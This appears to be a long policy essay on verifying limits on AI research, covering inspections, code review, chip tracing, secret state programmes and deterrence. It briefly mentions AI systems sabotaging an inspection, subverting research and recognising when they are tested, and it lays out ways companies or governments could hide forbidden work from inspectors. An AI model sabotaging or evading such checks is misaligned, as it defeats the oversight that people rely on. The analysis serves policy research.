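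A more basic limit is that these arrangements were not meant to enforce a restriction on research. None of the four assignments at OpenAI is to check how much research AI systems do or how fast the company is progressing. If a law banned better model designs, auditors who could not see the architecture could not tell whether a company had complied.

Inspectors would still benefit from working inside laboratories. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Inspectors who waited for a finished model would also miss automated research, because it too happens earlier in development.

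But access is of little use without enough people and time. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones.

Much of the dispute over secrecy concerns publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. A public regulator could settle this part of the dispute by using inspectors who report to it in confidence and would not need to publish a company's methods. That would work well within one country, but an American company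 would be very unlikely to give a Chinese inspector the same freedom.

### Registering plans and reading code

Regulators could also require companies to submit research plans before starting work. American hospitals and universities already do this for studies on people, and drug companies do it for clinical trials. A plan shows only what the company intends, so the company could still run a different experiment from the one it registered. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations. A company caught running an unregistered experiment could also hardly claim that it had misunderstood the rules.

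Registration requires a reviewer to predict where research will lead, which even the researchers often can't do. It also exposes a company's most valuable secrets at the earliest possible moment. A less revealing option is to have employees from several divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is under way. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. Statements about research would cost little, though Scher thinks they would fail against a highly competent cheat.

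Code records what people did rather than what they planned. An AI reviewer could read all of a company's code and report only possible violations, so no human inspector would have to see the rest. Companies already use AI to review code for bugs. For inspections, they would also have to prove that the review covered everything. The AI would have to be hard to trick, and it would have to be checked for any tendency to sabotage the inspection.

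False alarms limit how private the method can be, because people would have to read the flagged code to tell which alarms are real. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes to its code each day, and one of them uses a forbidden technique. An AI reviewer that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless changes would probably flag that one, along with about 100 harmless changes.

Scher's most useful suggestion is that inspectors review the code for large training runs and look for methods that nobody knew before the restriction began. A company might discover a better method on eight hidden chips, but it would probably need a large cluster to get the full benefit, and inspectors could notice the new method there. This partly makes up for their inability to see small experiments. To tell a new method from an old secret one, inspectors would need a list of every method already known,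 including those that each company keeps secret.

### Checking what the chips compute

Computer records can be false, but inspectors could test them by repeating part of the work. During a training run, the company would save its code, its data and regular snapshots of the model. Inspectors would choose some intervals between snapshots at random and redo the training from the start of each. If the result matched the next snapshot, the record for that interval would probably be accurate.

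Random checks are more likely to detect large violations than small ones. If 10% of the intervals are false, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of hitting at least one. If only 1% are false, the chance drops to 26%, and inspectors would need about 300 checks to reach 95%.

The company will not want to hand over its model so that inspectors can repeat the reported work. They would need a computing cluster that both sides trusted not to leak the model or falsify the results, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult to achieve. Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, which is how to recognise code and data designed to pass a partial check. Repeating the reported work also wouldn't reveal unreported work. To detect that, inspectors could measure the electricity the chips use and compare it with what the reported work should have needed, but small experiments could fall within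 the margin of error.

Devices on the cables between chips could check the data passing through, and the chips could do part of the checking themselves. Nvidia and other makers already sell or have announced chips with Confidential Computing, a set of security features meant to let two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing it to each other. An inspector could use this to test a company's model without seeing the model or showing the company the test. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect present versions to be hackable, and a government would worry that a rival's chip supplier had built in a secret way around the security features.

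A simpler approach is to make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections between groups of chips. Groups that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its adjustable numbers, but to answer customers they only need to send out text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside.

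Suppose a model has 100 billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, so each training update is about 200 gigabytes. Suppose also that a group of chips serving customers writes 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, which comes to 0.4 megabytes a second. If the group's outside connection were limited to one megabyte a second, customers would notice nothing, but a single update would take more than two days to send. Even if engineers compressed the updates a hundredfold, each would take over half an hour, and a training run needs many thousands of them.

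Limiting connections between groups of chips would hinder very large runs but do little to restrict research, because researchers could still experiment within each group. One group of 128 H100s is 16 times as large as the hardware used for many of Barnett's innovations, and it could reach 10^24 FLOP on its own in about seven and a half months.

### Could tests reveal hidden progress?

If research had stopped, models should stop improving. Inspectors would have reason to investigate if a company's newest model performed much better than its permitted computing power could explain. This check requires little access to secrets, so it could work even where a government didn't allow auditors into laboratories.

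A test score can justify an investigation, but it is weak evidence of a violation. Nobody can accurately predict how capable a model should be from the resources used to build it. Many models can also tell when they are being tested, and a company could hide its best model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. Even with access to unreleased models, METR could give only a wide range for Anthropic's acceleration.

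### A model that may serve customers but not do research

To see how these methods work together, suppose a company is allowed to sell access to its current model but not to use it to make AI more capable. Inspectors know how many chips the company has and keep a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model.

If the company trained a successor on thousands of chips, several records should reveal it. The chips would be training when they were supposed to be serving customers, and the fingerprint of the deployed model would change as soon as the company put the new one into service. To hide this, the company would have to falsify its logs for months.

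Now suppose the laboratory trains nothing large, but sets 1,000 copies of the permitted model to work on better algorithms. By the earlier estimate, a company as large as OpenAI would need only one twenty-thousandth of its daily tokens for this. If inspectors could account for 99% of the tokens, the remaining 1% would be enough to run 200,000 copies. Someone would therefore have to check what the model's output is about, as well as how much of it there is.

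A breach would often leave evidence. Logs from internal accounts would contain prompts about training methods, new code would appear in the company's files, and the experiments would use chips. Classifiers (AI programs that sort text by topic) could search the logs without a person seeing most of them. Many companies already scan their models' output for forbidden uses. Adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy, according to Scher, but proving to an outside inspector that the scan covered everything would be very hard.

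A more careful company would disguise its research as a customer's. It could pay a contractor to open an ordinary customer account, use it to request the research and send back the results. Some real customers also ask for help with machine learning, so the contractor's requests might not stand out. Inspectors could find the connection in payment records or notice that code written for a customer had turned up in the company's own files. But they would need to read customer data, which METR is not allowed to do at Anthropic.

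A company could also disguise restricted research as safety research, since what a team learns about a model's faults can help it make the next model stronger. Even if the records were complete and accurate, inspectors and the company could still disagree about what the work was for.

Some breaches would leave no useful record. A researcher could ask the model several permitted questions, see how the answers fit together and remember the resulting idea until the restriction ended. If someone copied the model to unregistered chips, its later use would not appear in any log at the declared site. A slow outside connection would make copying difficult. At one megabyte a second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days, though an employee might carry it out on a disk.

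The untraceable breaches at the declared site depend on human memory, so they are slow. Automated research on the scale needed for an explosion involves thousands of AI systems writing, running and comparing experiments, which creates an enormous number of records. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing such research if they could read those records and knew they were complete, but at present they could not read them or confirm their completeness with much confidence.

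### Measuring how much of the research AI does

Checking compliance with a speed limit, or with a cap on the share of research done by AI, requires regular data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far automation has gone, how it affects progress, and whether human oversight of the research is keeping up with the need for it.

| Source of the data | Proposed measures |
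|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI systems and mixed teams; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in computing needed for the same performance |
| Staff surveys | How people use AI and how much faster they think it makes them; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; the share of AI-produced work with defects; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
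| The organisation | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing; computing's share of research spending; what AI systems may do without human approval |

For the company in the example, the most direct measure would be how it splits its computing between customers and internal use. If it may use its model only for customers, a growing share of internal use needs an explanation. Chan and colleagues list this split among four measures that companies could report to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. The others are AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, and computing's share of research spending. Industry totals would protect trade secrets but could not show which company had broken a rule.

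Any single measure can mislead. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on researchers and $3 billion on computing. If it doubles its computing budget to run larger experiments, computing's share of the total rises from 60% to 75%, although AI does no more of the research than before. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures together. A rise in the number of important decisions that involve AI would be more worrying if AI-produced work also contained more defects.

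*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticizes the proposal for not saying when a company should have to stop. It adds that none of the figures Anthropic publishes shows whether its staff still understand the work. Without a stopping rule, a regulator could collect all 14 measures every month and still have no agreed reason to act.

### How long the missing tools would take

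Governments could start using registers, inspections, interviews and signed statements as soon as they wanted to, but most of the technical tools are not ready. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the large majority of the methods they studied needed years of research first.

They gave their most encouraging estimate for a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and compares the chip's memory with the work its owner has reported. Its case could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. If they started now and took the full two years, installation could not begin until near the end of 2028, which is also Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research.

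AI models that refuse to help break international agreements would also take a few years to develop, and Scher and Thiergart thought this feasible only for systems like those of 2024. Building such refusal into much more capable systems might be as hard as alignment. Baker and colleagues give no completion dates. They found plausible ways to tackle every problem they identified, but expect clever cheaters to get past the technical checks until engineers have made substantial progress.

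Scher and Thiergart think that greater access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who is allowed to read the code doesn't need a device that checks it without reading it. A government that wanted to verify a restriction next year would therefore have to ask for more intrusive inspections than one that could wait until 2030.

### The privacy objection

That intrusion could be severe. Scher's list includes putting monitoring software on researchers' work computers and having them work in secured offices without their own phones. He warns that governments could misuse some of the methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Baker and colleagues add that badly designed verification could leak secrets and concentrate power in inspectors' hands. Even honest inspectors might enforce vague rules clumsily and deter people from work the rules weren't meant to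 forbid.

One reply is to watch only large amounts of computing. Almost nobody owns thousands of AI chips, so most people and university laboratories would never meet an inspector. Another is to use secure hardware, where a program could examine a model or a log and release only whether the company passed or failed. Governments could also require several parties to approve any penalty, so that no single country could use the system against its rivals.

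These replies are convincing for large training runs but much less so for research. A rule about thousands of chips doesn't cover an experiment that uses eight, and inspectors often can't give a piece of code a simple pass or fail because it is debatable whether it counts as forbidden research. To find such work, inspectors have to look more closely at people.

Scher argues that inspectors would have few people to monitor, probably tens of thousands worldwide. Many employees who handle state secrets already accept monitored computers and secured rooms as a condition of the job. The comparison is fair for staff at a handful of companies, but many AI researchers would have these conditions imposed on them, whereas people who handle state secrets knew the conditions when they chose the work.

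Automation could make compliance easier to check. If AI systems do most of the research, inspectors can monitor those systems closely without intruding on researchers' private lives. Monitoring an AI system also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. But the same models also talk to millions of customers, and inspectors who excluded those conversations would miss research that a company hid by running it through a customer account.

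## Could a government carry on in secret?

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about, so a government could sign a restriction, move part of its research somewhere secret and carry on. It would not need to work fast, because its rivals would have stopped. Suppose it starts six months behind the leaders and works at a tenth of the usual pace. It would never catch up in an open race, but if the leaders stand still, it draws level after five years and then pulls ahead. If the secret project produced the first superintelligence, the government might be able to disarm everyone else before they knew the project existed.

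Unlike companies, governments can also pay for chips and power stations from secret budgets and imprison people who leak. Every signatory would know this about the others, so even a government that wanted to comply might cheat for fear that others were cheating.

For the plan to work, the project must stay hidden until it succeeds, and it must succeed with only the chips and people the government can hide. The other countries must also be unable to stop it or catch up once they find out. Secret weapons programmes provide some evidence on all three conditions.

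### Secret weapons programmes

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded the programme it had promised to end. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether this was true. Firm evidence of the whole programme came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. By then the programme's scientists had bred bacteria that resisted antibiotics, and its factories could make anthrax by the tonne.

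After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq spent about ten years and billions of dollars secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Throughout, it belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. Foreign intelligence agencies suspected a secret programme but badly underestimated it. They learned the truth in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept far more intrusive inspections. A defector helped the inspectors know what to look for. Iraq also hid a biological weapons programme until 1995. Suppliers' records helped expose it by showing that Iraq had imported much more growth medium (the food on which laboratories grow bacteria) than its hospitals could use.

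Libya revived its secret nuclear programme in 1995 and bought equipment from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American and British intelligence agencies had penetrated the network. In October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted, and two months later Libya gave up the programme. Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, with North Korean help. American analysts noticed the building in satellite images but couldn't tell what it was until Israel obtained photographs from inside. Israel destroyed the reactor in September 2007.

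| Programme | Time in secret | What revealed it | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 17 years after the convention | A defector, after an accident had raised suspicion | Large-scale production and new strains |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | About 10 years | Defeat in war, inspections and a defector | A little enriched uranium, no bomb |
| Libyan nuclear weapons | About 8 years | Spies in the supply network | Some centrifuges, no enriched uranium |
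| Syrian reactor | About 6 years | Photographs from inside | A nearly complete reactor that never ran |

These cases support the first part of the objection. Governments kept large programmes secret for six to 17 years, which would be more than enough time for an AI project if progress stayed close to its present pace. But three of the four governments never got the weapon they wanted. The Soviet Union did, but it gained no decisive lead, and the treaty it had signed did not provide for inspectors. The sample is also biased, because the table omits any programme that was never discovered.

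The Soviet case is especially discouraging for anyone who relies on defectors. If roughly 30,000 people worked on the programme in an average year, they put in about 500,000 person-years before one of them gave the West decisive evidence. At that rate, it would take an average of about 500 years for a defector to expose an AI project with 1,000 staff. The rate would surely be higher among scientists who could travel, could expect a reward and understood the whole project, since most Soviet staff had none of these advantages.

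The American and British governments made the opposite error about Iraq, which they said had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors returned in November 2002, found no proof and asked for more time, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the invading governments set up to find the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in 1991. An Iraqi exile known as Curveball, the main source for claims about mobile biological laboratories, later admitted that he had lied.

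Iraq destroyed many of its weapons without witnesses or good records, so it couldn't prove they were gone. A country that shut down AI work the same way could come under suspicion for years. Witnesses and records therefore protect compliant governments as well as helping to catch violators.

### What would give an AI project away?

Scher expects AI research to be harder to spot than past weapons programmes. It needs relatively few chips, and only the chips and the buildings that hold them have much of a physical footprint.

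The chips nevertheless help investigators a great deal because they come from so few places. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Records of chip sales could help expose a secret AI project, as records of growth medium sales helped expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for those the government had hidden before signing. That stock could not grow, and the chips would gradually wear out.

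*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows that many AI chips can already be traced using public information. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It had located the buildings for only 15% of the total, but it was looking only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

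Data centres are easy to find only if they are large. A site with 10,000 H100 equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs an unusual amount of cooling equipment for its size. In one test, an automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it. Smaller data centres need only the kind of cooling that hospitals and hotels have. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, while only roughly 300 to 1,300 draw more than 10 megawatts.

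Electricity records have similar limits. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, so 1.5 million would need nearly two gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. But the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, and after four years at that rate the same computing would take only about 300 megawatts.

Finding a building doesn't establish what happens inside it. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who is using it. The Syrian reactor posed a similar problem until someone produced photographs.

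A secret project would also have to hide its recruitment of researchers. Perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance frontier AI, so recruiting 300 of the best would take a noticeable part of a small profession. Rivals could watch for researchers who stop publishing or change jobs without explanation, much as Flyorov noticed in 1942 that papers on fission had vanished. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists common objections to the idea that anyone could keep an intelligence explosion secret, including that the risk of leaks grows with the number of people who know and that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out anyway.

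Governments could encourage leaks by offering rewards to informants and asylum to them and their families, as Scher suggests. He models the rewards on an American programme for reporting financial crime, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests interviews with researchers and officials, and search warrants from an international judge the host country has accepted. These would be much easier to use in an open society than in a closed one.

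Automation will make human informants scarcer, because a project in which AI systems do most of the research may need only a small human staff, and AI systems don't defect. But informants may also become more important. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that they will, because AI will make technical collection of intelligence cheap but fill it with disinformation and noise.

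Countries would not have to rely on one another's honesty. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 explicitly let each side monitor the other with its own satellites and sensors, and forbade interference with that monitoring. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor AI computing without another government's help.

### How much computing could stay hidden?

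China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, according to a published Plan A estimate. The median is 1.5 million H100 equivalents. The estimate, which a reader quotes in the discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A*, assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that both the diversion and the American enforcement are competent.

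| Estimate | What could stay hidden | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten, single sites | Most sites well below 10,000 H100 equivalents | No deliberate concealment |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, single sites | Perhaps a site of 10,000 to 100,000 | Deliberate concealment |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, all sites together | About a million chips | Public information only |
| Plan A | 0.1–1.4% of world computing | Competent enforcement, and a diversion that began a year earlier |

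All of these figures are uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten took the 10,000 limit from one researcher's analysis, and they regard deliberate concealment as especially uncertain. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The Plan A team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that more work could improve the analysis a great deal. Its estimate also covers only the start of the deal, so investigators would have more chances to find the chips afterward.

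Running at 40% of top speed, even 10,000 H100s would reach the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. In a year they could perform about 25 times as many calculations as OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B. The draft allows only 16 H100s outside monitored sites, about 1/600 of the number a satellite search can reliably find. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to combine satellite images with data on chip sales and electricity use, mandatory reports, surprise inspections and informants.

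A hidden project would still be tiny compared with the rest of the world. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Plan A team calculated that a government with 1.5% of the world's computing would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That is one reason the plan aims to finish in 2040 rather than hold progress back indefinitely.

The estimate of more than a decade is plausible, but it assumes that methods would improve much more slowly in secret under a ban. If the computing needed for a given result continued to halve every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith uses, then after about four years 1.5% of the world's chips could do what all of them can do now. But that rate comes from a large, open research community. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. At 10%, methods would improve at 18% of the old pace in the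 growth model with a = 0.75, and the four years would become about 23.

It also assumes that the deal starts early enough. In the discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A*, one of the plan's authors writes that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins well into an intelligence explosion. By then a government could hide a copy of a model that does AI research well, and its shortage of human researchers would hardly matter. In the scenario, the deal begins a year before AI systems can take over all the coding at an AI company, and the author would prefer to start even earlier. The acceleration at Anthropic suggests that governments may already be late.

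A breakthrough in algorithms would make all of these estimates wrong. One reader pointed out that, by one estimate of the brain's computing speed, 1.5 million H100 equivalents can perform at least as many operations per second as 1.5 million human brains. If Byrnes is right that someone could find an algorithm as efficient as the brain's, a hidden project would have far more hardware than it needed. Plan A's strict limits on new algorithms would reduce this danger, but only if inspectors could enforce them.

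Sharing such a discovery only between governments would create a different problem. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant proposed that American and Chinese officials work in each other's laboratories while keeping advanced methods from the public. Another replied that once those laboratories found an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments would know it, and each could run it without the other noticing. The agreement would depend on both governments being too afraid of superintelligence to run the algorithm.

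### The chance of detection over several years

A hidden project has to avoid discovery every year until it finishes, so modest chances of detection add up. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that three independent channels could expose a project: chip records with a 20% chance each year, satellite and electricity data with 20%, and human sources with 30%. The chance that all three miss it in a given year is:

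0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448

They therefore have about a 55% chance of detecting the project within one year. The chance of missing it two years running is 0.448², or about 20%, so the chance of detecting it within two years is 80%. Within five years it is 98%.

Real channels are not independent. A small project leaves less evidence of every kind, and a competent security service makes all three channels less likely to work. Agencies may also count the same source twice, for example when two of them hear one informant's story by different routes. The years are not independent either, because whatever hid the project last year will probably hide it this year.

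Suppose half of all secret projects are careless and half are careful. If the yearly chances for the three channels are 35%, 35% and 50% with a careless project and 5%, 5% and 10% with a careful one, the averages are still 20%, 20% and 30%.

| Time in secret | Independent channels | Half careless, half careful | Careful projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 49% | 19% |
| 2 years | 80% | 65% | 34% |
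| 5 years | 98% | 82% | 65% |
| 10 years | Over 99% | 94% | 87% |

A government that has decided to break a major treaty is likely to be careful, so the last column is probably the best guide to the worst case. In that column, the chance of detection depends most on how long the project takes. A careful project would probably finish undetected if it needed two years, but probably not if it needed ten. Anything that slows the hidden work, such as a smaller stock of chips or tighter control of new methods, therefore makes detection more likely.

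Evidence from one channel can also make evidence from another more useful. An unusual building may mean nothing until a defector explains it, and a defector's story is more convincing if chip records support it. This kind of dependence raises the chance of discovery, but only if the agencies share what they know.

Better detection also produces more false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a particular country is running a secret project. If intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 55% of cases where a project exists and in 10% of cases where none does, an alarm is correct only about 22% of the time. Cutting false alarms to 1% would raise that to 74%. After the false alarm over Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, a sensible government would want an inspection before acting on an alarm. Negotiators could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's short-notice inspections.

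### What could other countries do about it?

After finding a hidden project, other governments would still have to stop it. The draft agreement provides for ordinary pressure, such as sanctions and visa bans, and lets its members disrupt the development of superintelligence if they have to. But if the project is close to success, sanctions may take too long to work.

Countries that discovered a secret project could resume their own research. If the cheating government has 1.5% of the world's computing, everyone else has about 66 times as much. A project discovered early would therefore have gained little, unless it had already started to accelerate by itself. But resuming research would bring back the race that the restriction was meant to prevent. Plan A strengthens the threat to resume by letting declared computing grow. Tom Davidson objects that the extra chips are "dry tinder" that could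 fuel an intelligence explosion if the rules collapse.

A harsher option is sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their argument has three steps:

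1. If a state races to superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or not. A state that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, and one that keeps control could dominate everyone.
2. The rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project before it finishes, by anything from covert cyberattacks on a training run to military strikes on data centres.
3. A state that expects this has little to gain from trying.

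Hendrycks and colleagues think AI superpowers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. The threat of sabotage doesn't require a treaty, but it could support one by giving a government tempted to cheat another reason not to.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has an important weakness. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat to retaliate after an attack, which is unmistakable. An AI project involves no equivalent event, so its rivals would have to attack before it had done any harm, based on what they thought it was about to do.

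Critics doubt that rivals could see a secret project clearly. thezvi argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that deterrence works only if everyone is confident that other major powers take superintelligence seriously, that they would attack to prevent it, and that the attack would either succeed or lead to total war. Rivals might not notice a project, or might not understand how close it was to succeeding. Even if they suspected the truth, they might not risk a war over it. He points out that North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons.

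*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates part of this objection. Its executive summary says the arrangement could need care to maintain, and recommends openness about data centres, agreed steps of escalation, and sites far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. The paper also says states should distinguish clearly between acceptable and destabilising projects, and use AI to help with inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues count surveillance of rival projects among the "wicked problems" that have no permanent solution. However, thezvi reports that they think a state could not hide a single enormous programme aimed at winning a monopoly.

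These replies are reasonable for the largest data centres, which any major power can already find. They are much weaker for a project of 10,000 or 100,000 chips, because openness about declared sites reveals nothing about undeclared ones, and a state can't sabotage a site it hasn't found.

Without agreed rules, rivals have to judge how close a project is to superintelligence, which even its own staff may not know. If a restriction limited the number of chips outside monitored sites, rivals would only need to establish that a large undeclared site exists. That is a much simpler question, but governments can still get it wrong, as the US and British governments did when they concluded in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

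Past attacks on secret programmes had mixed results. Israel's strike on the Syrian reactor ended that project without a war. Its 1981 strike on Osirak destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then put far more money and people into a programme it hid until 1991. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Thezvi reports that Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to delay an AI project by months, but isn't confident of even that and doubts that a few months would matter much.

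A simple calculation shows what a threat has to achieve. Let p be the chance that rivals discover the project and stop it before it finishes. Let G be what the cheating government expects to gain from success and L what it expects to lose if they stop it. Cheating pays only if:

(1 − p) × G > p × L

If the careful project in the table needs two years, p is at most 34%, and the threat deters the government only if the loss would be about twice the gain. If rivals would act on only half of their discoveries, p falls to 17% and the loss would have to be about five times the gain. A government that expected superintelligence to make it supreme could hardly imagine a loss that large, short of a nuclear war. If the project needs ten years, a loss about 1.3 times the gain is enough to deter the government, even if rivals act on only half of their discoveries.

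The formula treats failure as the only danger to the cheating government. If its leaders thought that a rushed superintelligence might kill them too, G would be smaller and a weaker threat would be enough to deter them. Convincing governments of that danger may therefore do as much to prevent secret projects as better satellite surveillance would.

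## Could a small clandestine group set off the explosion?

Private groups have far less money than governments, but there are many more of them. A company outside the agreement, a criminal organisation or a few academics could try to continue the forbidden research.

Academics have the skill but few chips. Scher expects rogue academics and other poorly funded researchers to make progress slowly or through a completely new approach to AI, if at all. A start-up in a permissive country could hire staff and buy chips openly until other governments put pressure on its government. Scher and colleagues guess that without worldwide enforcement, an agreement between the United States and China would hold only until the next-closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. Criminals are used to hiding purchases, but they can profit from existing models, so they have little reason to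 pay for years of uncertain research. An ideological group might have the strongest motive but also the most trouble recruiting.

Any of these groups would need compute, skilled people and a capable model to start from. Better methods reduce the compute needed, automation reduces the need for skilled people, and every public release of a powerful model makes a starting model easier to get.

### How fast a limit on compute erodes

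If training today's best model takes 10^26 FLOP, a round number for illustration, a hidden group with about 160 H100s could do a hundredth of that computation in six months. That is ten times as many chips as the draft agreement allows outside monitored sites. The chips would have cost about $5 million in 2025 and would draw roughly 0.2 megawatts, far too little power for a satellite search to detect.

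If methods improve so that the same result takes g times less compute each year, the group can match today's best model after:

years = log(100) / log(g)

Published values of g vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found roughly a threefold gain a year. Carlsmith uses an eight-month halving time based on that estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives that estimate a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, based on updated data.

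*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a sixfold rate. It places 179 models on a single scale of capability and uses families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to measure how much capability extra compute adds. Leading models had improved by more than their extra compute could explain, and the paper credits the rest to better methods. The estimate depends heavily on which family is used. Llama 2 implies a fourfold gain a year and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

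MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach each level of capability fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave the 60-fold in the title. The author forecast a rate of 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. A handful of models determines each trend, and Epoch AI points out that the method sometimes produces absurd rates such as 30,000-fold. In the paper's LessWrong discussion, one commenter found rates of 16 to 26 reasonable for the falling cost of a benchmark score, but too high for algorithmic progress itself.

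All three rates come from a period when AI research was legal and heavily funded. Nobody has measured progress under a research ban, so the last row of the table is an assumption.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Published uncertainty | Wait for a group with a hundredth of the compute | Wait with a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Language models, 2012–2023 | 1.5 to 64 | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
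| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1 to 50 | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2 to 200, around a forecast of 20 | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.3-fold | Assumed, with research restricted | None | 17.6 years | 26 years |

The first three rows show what could happen if governments limited chips but not research. A limit set a hundred times below the danger level would last about two to four years. The final row shows why some people want to restrict research too.

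Cheaper hardware would shorten every wait. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. If the group could keep upgrading its chips to match that growth, the 17.6-year wait would fall to about seven years. A research ban would therefore still need controls on new chips.

### Do small groups get the full benefit?

The rates above may overstate how much a group with little compute gains from better methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects four estimates of yearly efficiency gains, ranging from 1.09-fold to 3.2-fold. The lowest includes only improvements that work equally well at every scale. At that rate, the hidden group would wait about 50 years.

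That estimate comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with a lot of compute. They put the total gain at small scales at under 100-fold over the 11 years to 2023, which is at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the group with a hundredth of the frontier's compute would need at least 11 years.

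But those small experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of what the hidden group could use. Eight H100s can perform 10^23 FLOP in about a year, and Epoch AI calculates that the same results imply a gain of about 2.2-fold a year at this scale. The wait would then be less than six years. That calculation is also uncertain, because it extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Still, a group with one good server may already have enough compute to benefit from most of the known improvements.

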